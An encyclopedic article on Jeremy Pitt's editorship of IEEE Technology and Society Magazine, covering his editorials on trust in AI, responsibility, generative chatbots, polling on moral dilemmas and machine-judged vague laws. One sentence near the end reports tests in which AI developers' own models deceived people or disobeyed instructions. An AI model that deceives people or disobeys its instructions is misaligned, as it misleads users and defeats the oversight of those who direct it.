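# Jeremy Pitt's editorship of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine and his editorials on AI ethics

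## Pitt's term as editor and the magazine's special issues

IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is a quarterly about how technology affects people. The Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), a specialist society within the engineers' professional body IEEE, publishes it. SSIT calls the magazine its flagship publication on the page *Technology and Society Magazine*. Jeremy Pitt, Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organizing Systems at Imperial College London, was editor-in-chief from 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2023. He used his editorials to argue about trust in AI, machine ethics, regulation, surveillance and democracy.

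An editorial in the magazine is an opinion piece published on the editor's authority, whereas a refereed article must first satisfy outside reviewers. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the contents page for the December 2023 issue, marks six refereed articles with an asterisk. Only subscribers can read those six, while most of the columns are free. Pitt co-authored two of the six, so he published both editorials and refereed articles, sometimes in the same issue.

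### Appointment and succession

Pitt followed Katina Michael, then a professor at the University of Wollongong in Australia, who had served two three-year terms. In the appointment notice from IEEE SSIT, he said that scientists and technologists could no longer distance themselves from the legal, social and political implications of their inventions. He repeated the old maxim that technology is neither good nor bad, and added that "it is not neutral either, if only because design is never neutral". His reason matters because, if people design values into a product, someone can answer for those values. Pitt's later editorials on AI repeatedly rely on this premise.

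Pitt's farewell editorial, *The End of Exploring* (2024), was the last opinion piece in the December 2023 issue and went online the following January. In it he thanked Michael for putting him forward as editor and wished well to his successor, Ketra Schmitt of Concordia University in Montreal. In *A Social Technical Journey to SSIT*, Schmitt (2024) thanked Pitt for a year of guidance and training and wrote that no implementation of technology is free from bias, a view Pitt had also held.

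### The research behind the editorials

Pitt came to the post from computer science, where he builds formal models of social processes. He uses computational logic to write down the kind of rules a community might adopt, and studies how software agents can use them to share scarce resources, for example in a network of sensors with no fixed infrastructure. Much of the theory comes from Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel laureate whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) dealt with common-pool resources such as fisheries and irrigation water, which many people draw on and can exhaust. Ostrom found communities that had successfully governed such resources under rules they made themselves, although a standard expectation was that users would ruin them unless the state or a private owner took charge. She drew a set of design principles from these cases, one of which is that outside authorities must grant at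 least minimal recognition of the right to self-organise. Pitt, Diaconescu and Bollier (2014), in *Technology for Collective Action*, had already applied these ideas to smart grids, homes and cars, which they said depend on rules agreed by the people involved.

Pitt's first editorial, *One at a Time, and All at Once* (2018), applied the same ideas to parkrun, a free, timed five-kilometre run held in public parks every Saturday morning. Parkrun began in 2004 with one event in London, and by December 2017 it had grown to more than 1,300 parks and 2.5 million registered runners. Pitt attributed its durability to institutions that partly match Ostrom's principles, volunteers with good leadership, and sparing use of technology. Runners need little more than a printed barcode. Medical researchers may use the anonymised results, but parkrun does not exploit its data as some large IT companies do.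 Pitt conceded that parkrun is not a common-pool resource problem, so the example illustrates Ostrom's principles without testing them. He also joked that his enthusiasm for Ostrom's work made him see collective-action problems everywhere.

In the editorial, Pitt also wanted contributors to ask "should we do this?" as well as whether they could. He rejected what he called the "Oppenheimer defense", the argument that engineers only develop a technology and others decide how to use it. He wanted advocacy to be backed by evidence such as surveys, interviews or numerical data.

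### The main editorials

Pitt's author page on the magazine's website covers September 2019 to December 2023. The record for early 2019 is *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Volume 38* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The website can be wrong about authorship. It lists Pitt as the only author of *Against Modern Indentured Servitude (“I’m Spartacus”)* (2022), which he co-wrote with Maria Tzanou, a law scholar at Keele University. Some of the later pieces draw imagery from colonial history. Pitt (2022), in *The Digital Transformation and Modern Indentured Servitude*, likened personal data to indigenous land, and Pitt (2023), in *Futural Appropriation*, described an elite that extracts resources from its own country and citizens. The dates below are for the print issues, which often came out before the web versions.

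| Print issue | Editorial | Thesis or subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | *One at a Time, and All at Once* | Large collective benefits can begin with a single deed |
| March 2019 | *Facts, Policies, and Values* | Technology for restoring civil discourse and civic dignity |
| September 2019 | *Being Human in the Days/Daze of Big Data* | People make the design choices that let big data pull users' strings |
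| December 2019 | *Deepfake Videos and DDoS Attacks* | Deepfake videos are a new threat to democracy |
| March 2020 | *From Trust and Loyalty to Lock-In and Digital Dependence* | Platforms combine psychology with lock-in to create dependence |
| September 2020 | *The BigTech-Academia-Parliamentary Complex and Techno-Feudalism* | Unequal power, rather than consent, sets the terms of digital life |
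| December 2020 | *No More "De-Root and Rule"* | Obligations stem from human needs, and people need digital roots |
| March 2021 | *Governing in Bad Faith* | Rulers can suppress democracy while pretending to save it |
| June 2021 | *AI vs "AI"* | The label "AI" lets companies exert control without responsibility |
| September 2021 | *The Need for Public Interest Technology* | Well-designed systems can empower people and communities |
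| December 2021 | *Knowing the Unknowable* | A way to adjudicate vague laws would be neither infallible nor automatically desirable |
| March 2022 | *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism* | Democratic government has five preconditions, including legitimate consent |
| June 2022 | *The Digital Transformation and Modern Indentured Servitude* | Platforms appropriate data as colonists appropriated land |
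| March 2023 | *Toxic Technology* | Technology can enrich lives or tighten organisational control |
| June 2023 | *Futural Appropriation* | Once space for extraction runs out, only time is left |
| September 2023 | *ChatSh\*t and Other Conversations* | Generative AI is changing access to knowledge with too little debate |
| December 2023 | *The End of Exploring* | Advice on academic careers, with doubts about metrics |

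### Who chose the special issues

A special issue gathers articles on one theme, often under guest editors, and its contents don't necessarily reflect Pitt's own opinions. *Special Issue on Technology for Governance, Politics, and Democracy* (Kane and Novelli, 2019) brought together the March 2019 articles. Pitt wrote the editorial and co-wrote an article on democratising platforms, but the issue's call for a digital bill of rights came from the British politician Caroline Lucas.

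Several special issues came from SSIT's conference, the IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society (ISTAS). The *Special Issue on ISTAS 2017* appeared in September 2018. A year later, Pitt, Michael and Terri Bookman introduced one from ISTAS 2018 on technology, ethics and policy. Roba Abbas, Stephen Marsh and Kristina Milanovic guest-edited the December 2019 issue on ethics and system design. Other themes in the magazine's list of *Past Issues* include AI for a fair, just and equitable world (March 2021), the governance of AI through soft law (December 2021) and securitization, which means treating a problem as a matter of security (June 2023).

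### Public interest technology, September 2021

This issue came from ISTAS 2020, which Arizona State University hosted online from 12 to 15 November 2020. The symposium accepted 210 abstracts and papers from more than 400 authors in 27 countries. Its organisers, Katina Michael, Roba Abbas, Netra Chhetri, Nalini Chhetri and Salah Hamdoun, guest-edited the issue with Jumana Abu-Ghazaleh, president of Pivot for Humanity. They invited articles from among the presentations. The issue was the second of three special issues from the event, and the other two appeared in a sister journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*. Pitt wrote the September editorial and had already written a paper with Abbas and Michael for the first special issue.

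IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's issue page *Public Interest Technology* (2021) models public interest technology on public interest law and journalism. Under this model, technology becomes a public good under open, democratic governance, and the communities that will use a system define the good it is meant to do. The communities' role is the important condition because companies also claim to serve the public. The guest editors gave the example of Jigsaw, a Google business whose stated mission is to fight disinformation and censorship. Its claims had raised questions about who decides what counts as public benefit and who owns the software and the data.

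The guest editors proposed co-design, in which designers work "with" the people affected rather than only designing "for" them. Residents contribute knowledge of how they live, and professionals contribute technical or regulatory expertise where the project needs it. The designers stay involved until the community can run the system itself. The guest editors used "technology" to mean the whole arrangement of people, procedures and devices, so a community could decide to change a procedure without changing the device.

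The case for this is strongest where outsiders are likely to misjudge a need, and weaker where needs conflict. The guest editors wanted designers to reconcile a community's wishes with those of operators and regulators, but taking part in a discussion does not settle who has to give way. Ostrom's communities could enforce the rules they made, which gave them an advantage here.

### Modern indentured servitude, June 2022

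The June 2022 issue was the proceedings of a workshop, and Pitt was much more involved in it. The first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Equity, held online with the 2020 European AI conference, had examined AI and the United Nations' development goals, and its discussions identified pressing problems of human rights, personal safety and modern slavery. The second workshop, held with ISTAS 2021, examined those problems from the perspective of users and their lived experience, with less attention to policies and declarations. Pitt and Tzanou introduced the resulting issue.

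They defined indentured servitude as labour under a contract that binds one person to another until the worker clears a debt. It varies in severity. An apprentice may learn a trade this way, an unpaid internship shuts out those who cannot afford to work for nothing, and at worst the debt grows faster than the worker can repay it. The modern version covers anything comparable in digital life, whether or not anyone intended it. This stretches the term considerably, because debt defines the older form and people who cannot stop using their phones are not working off a debt. The cases share one-sided terms that people cannot in practice leave, though some of the articles show this far better than others.

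The closest fit is Michael's (2022) *A Case Study on the Deregulation of the Taxi Industry*, which Pitt had invited as a talk and which described two groups of American taxi drivers. New York's yellow cabs need a medallion, a permit the city has kept scarce since 1937. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of for-hire vehicles in the city rose from 50,000 to 130,000 as Uber and its rivals expanded, and medallions lost most of their value while their owners still had loans to repay. One driver, Mohammad Hossain, had bought his medallion in 2014 for $853,786. He later signed an agreement to repay $717,000 in three years, more than nine times what he would earn in that time at his income of $25,000 a year. Eight New York drivers took their own lives in the first half of 2018.

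App drivers were trapped by car leases instead. One of them, Abraham, showed records of a week in which he worked over 63 hours and made $350.16, of which Uber took $262.01 towards the lease, leaving him about $1.39 an hour. Medallion owners got relief only after a 15-day hunger strike in late 2021, when their average debt was around $600,000. The lender Marblegate agreed to cap debts at $170,000, with a city contribution of $30,000. Michael called for debt forgiveness and at least a minimum wage.

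The debts are real and the terms were ruinous. The study's account of pay is weaker because it relies heavily on what drivers said in videos and online posts. According to one website, Uber drivers in Phoenix averaged $12.81 an hour, but some drivers thought the real figure was closer to half that after expenses. The blame also extends beyond the platforms. Drivers accused New York City of inflating medallion prices before the crash, and predatory lenders made the loans. AI comes up mainly as a future prospect, and Michael expected driverless fleets to keep a badly paid human in the front seat to absorb legal liability.

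Most of the other contributions concern people with less bargaining power than the companies or institutions they deal with. Abbas and Michael wrote about technology for managing dementia, which can marginalise the person it is supposed to protect. Asimina Mertzani and Pitt argued that laws that stopped children from being coal miners could also stop them from being "data mines". Agnieszka Rychwalska discussed dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into poor choices, and Gardner complained that AI ethics neglects recourse and redress for citizens when systems go wrong. Tzanou looked at the use of AI on data about poor people and women. "Servitude" is a loose name for several of these serious harms, and the narrower term is more useful to a reader who wants to know what to do about a dark pattern.

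Pitt developed the analogy with land in his own editorial. Many conferences now open with an acknowledgement of country, which recognises the traditional owners of the land where they meet. Pitt proposed that servers do the same for data. Whenever a person's device connected, the server would "acknowledge the traditional owner of the data" in transit and express respect for rights to privacy, identity, location, attention and personhood. He wrote that this would be good "if it were at all possible", so the proposal is better read as a provocation than as a technical standard.

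Pitt's server message is based on the idea that people generate data with almost everything they do, and that companies then restrict access to the data and claim it as property. Users receive services in exchange, but Pitt argued that the pooled data is worth far more than all those services together. He did not estimate the difference. There is also a tension in the analogy with land, because his message names an owner even though he pointed out that owning land makes no sense to some indigenous peoples. An acknowledgement could make a hidden transfer visible, as he believed land acknowledgements do, but it would not return anything to anyone, and the harder work would be left to law.

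### Reception

Citation counts, the usual measure of how scholars receive a piece of writing, miss much of the response to an editorial. They leave out course reading lists, policy discussions and much of the web. For example, the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, carried extracts on its website from Pitt's editorial in the June 2022 issue and from Michael (2022), *Modern Indentured Servitude in the Gig Economy*, in the same issue. Neither extract would register as a citation. Citation counts also include self-citations and make no distinction between rebuttals and endorsements.

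Pitt put little value on such numbers. In *The End of Exploring* he told younger researchers not to compare themselves with their peers by metrics, and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its meaning once people adopt it as a target. He still cared about relevance, and in the same editorial told academics to keep asking what their research was for and to produce something that other people value.

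## Trust in AI, responsibility and chatbots

If design is never neutral, as Pitt held, then people can answer for what a machine does. He defended this view most fully in an editorial on trust with Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, researchers at Ontario Tech University in Canada. In *AI vs "AI"*, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt (2021) argued that companies use the term "artificial intelligence" to gain control over people while avoiding responsibility for the results.

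### How the label works

The paper distinguished AI as a technology from "AI" as a label. The technology ranges from simple systems, such as route planners and expert systems, to a machine with a mind, which was still largely hypothetical. The label, written in quotation marks, is a speech act, an utterance that does more than describe, as a promise does.

Suppose a firm has a program that sorts images and checks them against a list of rules, and the firm calls it "AI". Science fiction has led people to associate that term with exaggerated powers, so they credit the program with insight and start to see it as separate from the firm. When it harms someone, they blame the program, while the firm keeps the control that the program gave it. Pitt returned to this theme in a seminar, *Untrustworthy AI*, where he described AI as a tool for "abstracted power and abnegated responsibility".

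Some sellers also claim that their product is trustworthy but that they cannot control it after it is sold, because it keeps learning. The paper called this an unacceptable attempt to evade responsibility. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, since a maker who cannot control a product has little basis for vouching for it.

The argument depends on what listeners believe, but it includes no survey or experiment on whether the word "AI" changes whom people blame. Pitt had asked contributors for this sort of evidence in 2018. The argument relies mainly on two cases, and neither shows the whole sequence.

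### Webcams in call-centre workers' homes

The first case concerns a large, unnamed call-centre company. The details match Teleperformance, a French firm with about 380,000 employees in 34 countries. *Contact Centre Agents to be Monitored Via Webcam* (Read, 2021) reports that the firm told staff that webcams would check whether home workers were eating, looking at their phones or leaving their desks. An "artificial intelligence system" would scan at random for rule breaches and send a photo of any breach to a manager.

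To a computer scientist, this is signal processing, pattern recognition, classification and rule checking. Lewis and colleagues remarked that if a person did the same job, we might call it "mindless". They thought calling the software intelligent devalued the workers, who had to satisfy a machine with no understanding of their work.

The exaggeration and the unequal power are clear in this case, but the shift of blame is not, because the software would have passed its photos to a manager, who would still have had to decide what to do about them.

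Later reports show how much the monitoring depended on where a worker lived. Exit, an Albanian news site, reported that Teleperformance said it would not use the software in the UK, and that scrutiny would differ in other countries. In Albania, the data protection commissioner upheld a union's complaint, held the firm responsible and stopped it from monitoring employees remotely. One worker there said the company dismissed her after she objected to video monitoring in her parents' home, according to The Irish Times' *European call centre accused of intrusively monitoring home workers*. The company said that it complied with all local and international laws and that staff feedback was overwhelmingly positive. In Colombia, NBC News found that a contract asked workers to accept "AI-powered" cameras at home, according to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Colombia* (2021).

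### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and universities use to select students. Ministers wanted the replacement grades to follow a similar pattern to those of other years. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how Ofqual, the exams regulator, tried to achieve this.

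Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades in each subject at each school from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams. The rankings helped to determine whose grades moved up or down. Where there were fewer than 15 pupils at a school in a subject, counting past years as well, the model gave more weight to the teachers' predictions. One reason Ofqual did not simply accept those predictions everywhere was that they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year.

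The exam boards lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers submitted, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020). After a public outcry, the government reverted to the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, had called the calculated results "robust" and "dependable". He later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, as ITV News reported in *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on 'mutant algorithm'* (2020).

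Lewis and colleagues answered that the algorithm had almost certainly done exactly what people told it to. Ofqual's account supports this. Ministers set the aim and officials chose the model, so a pupil could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils at the same school had performed.

They wrote that the people who caused the trouble remained in their positions, which was partly wrong. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned in August 2020, and Johnson removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, a day later. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed. A civil service union accused the government of scapegoating officials, and the Institute for Government, a think tank on whose board Slater sat, published a comment headed *Gavin Williamson should go too*. Some of the blame therefore shifted from a minister to his officials, as well as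 to the algorithm.

The label "AI" also had little effect in this case. Ofqual called its method a standardisation model, and Johnson's phrase came after the failure, so nobody had tried to win pupils over by promising a clever machine. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) noted that people may have assumed a new "machine-led approach" had been introduced, although statistics help to set grade boundaries in a normal year. The regulator found that the teams had acted with integrity. It recommended that governments make clear who commissions a model, typically a minister, and who builds it.

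In January 2021 the education secretary promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms. Lewis and colleagues thought this passed responsibility down to the teachers, who would be blamed if grades went wrong again. If they were right, officials can evade responsibility without a computer, and "AI" is only one convenient excuse for doing so.

### The dispute with Joanna Bryson

Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, had gone further in *No One Should Trust AI*, a blog post for the United Nations University (Bryson, 2018). She defined trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She described AI as a set of techniques for developing software, so only other software techniques could be its peers. Since these do not trust anything, she concluded that no one can trust AI.

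Bryson's second argument does not depend on this definition. She held that people should not have to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that we know how likely it is to perform its task and can find the humans responsible when it causes damage. She rejected the objection that AI is too complex for this, arguing that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than software. She wrote that after every death caused by a "driverless" car, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. She wanted developers to record who changed the code and why, to test and monitor their products, and to be liable for harm unless they could prove that they had taken proper care.

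Lewis and colleagues attacked the definition using the example of service dogs. A guide dog is not its owner's peer and has made no promises, yet a blind owner trusts it not to lead them in front of a car. The dog trusts its owner too. Marsh has a service dog himself, Jessie, whom he described in a textbook chapter, *The Elephant in the Room*. The example is a good argument against the claim that trust exists only between peers, but it does less to show that anyone can trust software, because a dog is a social animal with needs and attachments of its own. Bryson had made a similar distinction when she wrote that legal deterrence cannot work on AI as it would on a human "or even another social animal".

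The authors replaced her definition with one from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988), he defined trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how likely one agent thinks it is that another will perform a particular action. The first agent must make this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action must affect what it does. For example, a pedestrian may step into the road if 99% sure that a driver will stop, but wait if only 80% sure. This definition does not require peers or promises, so a machine can be trusted if "agent" is defined broadly enough to include machines.

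Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) criticised Gambetta's definition in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, arguing that if trust were only a probability, the word would be redundant. In their example, a father worried about the boy accompanying his daughter asks about the boy's character and upbringing, because a number alone doesn't give him the grounds he wants for an estimate. On this view, trust includes beliefs about what the other party is able and willing to do. A webcam classifier can be accurate or inaccurate, but it has no goodwill to judge, which brings back some of Bryson's doubt. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) still described it as debatable whether the trusted party must be human.

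The editorial also accused Bryson of confusing "AI" as marketing with AI as a technology, and later with AI as a synthetic mind. The charge is hard to sustain, because she defined AI as a set of software techniques, which is close to how the editorial described the call-centre system.

In practice, the two sides held similar views. Bryson wanted people to know how likely a system is to do its job, and someone who relies on such an estimate without checking each result comes close to trusting the system in Gambetta's sense. Both sides held the people behind a system accountable, and the authors conceded that Bryson was "right on the mark" about how those people escape blame. But the authors doubted that telling the public not to trust machines would work. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass asked people to rate a computer they had just used. People rated it more kindly when they answered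 on that computer than on a different one, although they knew it was a machine.

Marsh was less firm about accountability when he wrote alone. His chapter discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages after its release on Twitter in 2016. He argued that experience had changed Tay as soon as it was released and that "There really is no-one to blame." The editorial condemned companies for making nearly the same excuse. Bryson's rule is the better answer, since Microsoft chose to release a system that learned from strangers to the public.

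### Four explanations, and the possibility of synthetic minds

Lewis and colleagues wanted the people affected by a system to receive an explanation they could understand of what it is doing, why and how it does it, and why it does it that way. They put this duty on humans because no AI could yet bear responsibility for its own behaviour.

The exam grades show how the four differ. The model calculated grades because ministers wanted results comparable with other years. It used schools' past results and teachers' rankings, and Ofqual chose this version largely because it had predicted grades most accurately in tests on earlier data. Ofqual published the technical details on results day, too late for pupils to object to the design. An earlier explanation would have helped, but it could not have settled whether a school's history should count against a pupil.

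The authors did not think that machines would always be just tools. They used "synthetic mind" to mean a machine intelligence that people build but that need not imitate a human one, and they compared it to the distributed brain of an octopus. They saw no obvious reason why being made by someone should prevent such a mind from ever bearing responsibility. They suggested that some kinds of synthetic mind might already exist and that how we treat AI now might matter later. They also warned that this debate could become a "weapon of mass distraction" from the conduct of companies.

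Here they disagreed more substantially with Bryson. She thought AI legal persons would be "the ultimate shell company", because a company could load its liabilities onto something that cannot be penalized. They could accept her rule for existing software and still leave the question open for future systems.

### The September 2023 editorial on generative AI

By 2023 the public was using large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. In *ChatSh\*t and Other Conversations* (2023), which he wrote alone, Pitt granted that chatbots were a powerful and convenient way to access knowledge. He wanted less speculation about the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence, and more discussion of what the technology and its owners were already doing, and he offered six talking points.

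The first was fraud. People had begun to say "you've been chatgpted" when, for example, a chatbot invented a plausible research paper and someone asked the supposed author for a copy. Pitt feared that groups would train chatbots on deliberately biased data, and that each section of society would believe its own chatbot.

Under greed, he described a familiar business model in which a company offers a free service until it dominates the market, then makes money through advertising or paid tiers. He imagined advertisers bidding to have their names announced before each answer, and saw nothing to prevent hidden product references in the text itself.

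After discussing paid tiers, Pitt turned to mental health care, where counsellors are scarce and some people have proposed chatbots as replacements. He concluded that chatbots would increase inequality whether they were better or worse than human counsellors, because a better chatbot would go to those who could afford it and a worse one to those who could not afford a human.

This argument is incomplete because it compares the chatbot with a human counsellor, whereas many people on a waiting list have neither. A mediocre chatbot might help them even as the gap between rich and poor widened, or it might give a health service an excuse to stop hiring. The first half of the dilemma also assumes a high price, although Pitt noted elsewhere in the editorial that a single query costs relatively little to answer and allowed that a better chatbot might become cheaper with time.

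His third point was sustainability. Training and running LLMs take energy, computing power and fresh water, and he asked whether the benefits justified using these resources. He gave no figures for the benefits or the resources used. His fourth point was theft, and he quoted the board-game designer Isaac Childres: "AI art very much feels like theft to me."

The last two points concerned lost skills. Programmers who rely on chatbots might become like assembly workers who can bolt components together but not repair them. Students might also lose the ability to analyse evidence, build an argument and persuade an audience. Pitt expected private schools and Oxbridge colleges to keep teaching these skills through debating societies, giving their students a lasting advantage over those who had relied on chatbots to produce their arguments.

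He ended by asking for "a very vocal protest". He expected little meaningful regulation until someone broke the "iron triangle" of technology firms, universities and legislators.

### How the talking points have fared

Pitt's advertising forecast was largely right. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2026) announced a test of advertisements for American users on the free and cheapest paid plans. The company said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. This is the business model Pitt predicted, but the hidden product placement he described would be different and more serious.

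Chatbots also still give confident wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. This share is not an overall error rate, and it varies widely between models. Pitt's warning to check the answers still applies, though the variation suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce the problem.

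A controlled study supports his worry about programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. This result resembles Pitt's example of the worker who cannot repair a component. However, the study covered only one short task and did not test his other claim, about rhetoric. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations also tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

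Pitt's view of existential risk has aged less well. He wrote that the "AI" did not "currently" present the existential threat, and that the untrustworthy party was the system of companies, universities and regulators behind it. He also remarked that exaggerated talk of threats to humankind was good for share prices. By writing "currently", he limited the claim to 2023 and conceded that AI might itself become dangerous, which fits his earlier openness to synthetic minds. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published tests in which their own models deceived people or disobeyed instructions. These results make it harder to treat existential risk as a distraction. They do not weaken his case for holding companies to account, because companies are still to blame for building a machine that is itself dangerous.

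### Trusting a large language model

After his term, Pitt returned to the subject with seven co-authors in the magazine article *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* (Powers, Urquhart et al., 2025). It moved the discussion from whether people can trust a machine to how the machine affects trust between people.

They began by rejecting the argument that LLMs are just the new pocket calculators. A calculator gives the same answer every time, works in one narrow field and does not chat to its user as if it were a person. Children usually learn some arithmetic before they get one, so they can tell when an answer looks wrong. An LLM is available to anyone at any age, on any subject. People who accept the comparison extend their trust in calculators to LLMs, which they ought to assess afresh.

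Powers and colleagues then applied a model from Lewis and Marsh's *What is it like to trust a rock?* (2022), in which someone deciding whether to trust looks for signs of competence, predictability, honesty and integrity, and willingness to act in the truster's interest. They argued that LLMs make several of these signs less informative, even when someone is deciding whether to trust another person. They also described "proxy trust", in which people trust a product because they trust the organisation that provides it, or the reverse. This way, commercial developers can inherit trust that people once gave to non-profit gatekeepers of knowledge.

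Their most useful addition concerns costly signals. A careful reference letter used to show an employer that the referee cared enough to spend time on it. It no longer does if anyone can generate one in 30 seconds. Online reviews have a similar problem, because a blackmailer can now produce convincing bad ones at almost no cost. Unlike the complaint about wrong answers, this argument gets stronger as the models improve, because better fakes are harder to tell from the real thing. However, the article's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the authors did not measure whether employers or customers had become worse at deciding whom to trust.

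Powers and colleagues wrote that the "agentic nature" of an LLM implies "active intent" to shape society. In the 2021 editorial, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt had warned against this way of speaking because it puts the machine in the place of the people who built it.

The article proposes practical remedies. Referees could attach evidence for their claims or phone the employer, universities could use closed-book or oral exams, and review sites could give more weight to guests who prove they stayed at the hotel. All of these take more time than the methods they would replace. The extra time is partly useful, since a signal that takes no effort to send is easy to fake, but honest referees, teachers and guests would also have to do the extra work.

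## Machine ethics, soft law and regulation

If people are responsible for what a machine does, they must decide how it should handle cases that people disagree about. One proposal is to collect human judgements about these cases and turn them into rules for the machine. Pitt and two co-authors criticised this approach in June 2021, and six months later Pitt considered what would happen if referees or courts adopted it.

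### Polling people on moral dilemmas

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone switches it to another track, where it will kill one. MIT researchers built a website, the Moral Machine, that asked the public to make similar choices for driverless cars. Lewis and colleagues called such questions "little more than tricks with words", because the people who make a car are responsible for whatever it "decides". They also argued that the answers are a poor basis for moral rules.

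Suppose most people would flip the switch in a trolley problem. A naive ethicist concludes that it is right to save the greater number, and an engineer builds this principle into a machine. The machine is then used in a case where five patients will die without transplants and one healthy person's organs would save them all. Under the principle, it should kill the healthy person, which most people reject. Lewis and colleagues credited this way of reading trolley problems to Winfield and colleagues. A poll about the trolley problem records what people chose but not why, so the ethicist can easily draw the wrong principle from it.

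A defender of polling could answer that the ethicist needs more polls, since including the transplant case might lead to a better principle that distinguishes diverting a danger from using someone's body to save others. Lewis and colleagues doubted that data from even several scenarios could replace understanding, and they recalled Aristotle's observation that the majority might be wrong anyway.

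In their second example, which is harder to answer, every car follows a rule never to hit young children, even if it must kill a middle-aged person instead. Once children realise this, gangs of them can run into the road for fun, and the cars will swerve into each other or into bystanders. A poll would not reveal this risk, because respondents judge a fixed scene, while the rule changes how people behave. Lewis and colleagues compared the mistake to setting up an experiment that rewards selfishness, observing selfish behaviour and then designing policy for selfish people. The communities Ostrom studied had instead made rules that rewarded cooperation.

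Neither example shows that machines cannot follow moral rules. The authors preferred the existing rules of the road and norms about crossing and predictable behaviour. Those rules work because drivers and pedestrians have adjusted to each other over time. A designer could try to anticipate such adjustments, but counting votes on a dilemma does not account for them.

### A disputed goal and a vague law

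Pitt (2021) moved from ethics to law in *Knowing the Unknowable*, using football as his example. A footballer is in an offside position if he is nearer the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Being in that position is an offence only if he becomes involved in play, for example by gaining an advantage from it.

France won the 2021 Nations League final against Spain with a goal by a player who had been in an offside position. The pass to him scraped the studs of a Spanish defender trying to intercept it. Under the laws of the game, an attacker is not considered to have gained an advantage from being offside if an opponent has deliberately played the ball, so the goal stood. Had the defender not touched the ball, the referee would have disallowed the goal. Some commentators thought the decision was technically correct but against the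 spirit of the game.

Pitt suggested replacing the complicated offside law with a single sentence, under which a player commits an offence by gaining an advantage from an offside position. The referee could then ignore an attacker whose toenail was over the line. But "gaining an advantage" is vague, which leads to a sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet after enough removals no heap is left. Similarly, no single centimetre seems to turn a harmless position into an unfair one.

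Pitt thought that a neutral group might still agree about most cases, even if nobody in it could state where the boundary lay. Football's authorities could collect the group's verdicts away from live matches and use them to train a machine-learning system. Under the shortest law of all, an offside position would then be an offence "if the computer says it is".

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose 1,000 neutral viewers watch clips of attackers at different distances beyond the offside line and vote on whether each gained an advantage.

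| Distance beyond the line (invented) | Viewers who see an advantage (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10% |
| 20 cm | 26% |
| 30 cm | 46% |
| 40 cm | 66% |
| 50 cm | 85% |

If the share rises steadily between 30 and 40 cm, a system that follows the majority will put its boundary at 32 cm. It will penalise a striker at 33 cm and let off one at 31 cm, although no viewer could see the difference. The only explanation for the penalty is that about 52% of this crowd would have voted against the striker. Another crowd might be stricter by four percentage points at every distance. A system trained on its votes would put the boundary at 30 cm and penalise both strikers. Each system would copy its crowd accurately, but the data could not show which crowd was right.

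Laws contain many arbitrary boundaries, and most cause little trouble. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is no more natural than one of 31, but a public authority chose it and can defend or change it, and drivers know it in advance. A realistic offside system would also account for things like the players' speed and angle, so its boundary might be too complicated for anyone to publish or follow.

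### Pitt's three objections

Pitt asked whether the possibility of such a system would make it desirable, infallible or accountable, and he answered "no" to all three.

Pitt accepted that it might be acceptable in football, where little more than bragging rights depend on the result. In politics and law, he wanted people to be able to scrutinise how officials interpret vague rules. His example was the US Senate, where Republicans blocked Barack Obama's Supreme Court nominee, Merrick Garland, and later rushed through a conservative replacement for Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Even their harshest critics accepted that they had broken no rules, but they had applied the rules inconsistently. Critics could point this out because the senators acted openly. If a computer had made the decision, the interpretation might have been hidden in the software. Pitt still saw a role for computers in drafting and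 applying law, alongside precedent and human interpretation.

Pitt's argument against infallibility was weaker. He wrote that big data and machine learning had failed in the pandemic because so much innovation had gone into making profits. He thought it would have been more useful to know that government austerity had run down Britain's stocks of protective clothing than to detect a toilet paper shortage from search queries. This is a complaint about what companies chose to build, and it does little to show that a trained system would misapply a law. He could have relied on his own remark about partisan supporters, since a system that perfectly copies a biased group's judgement can still be wrong.

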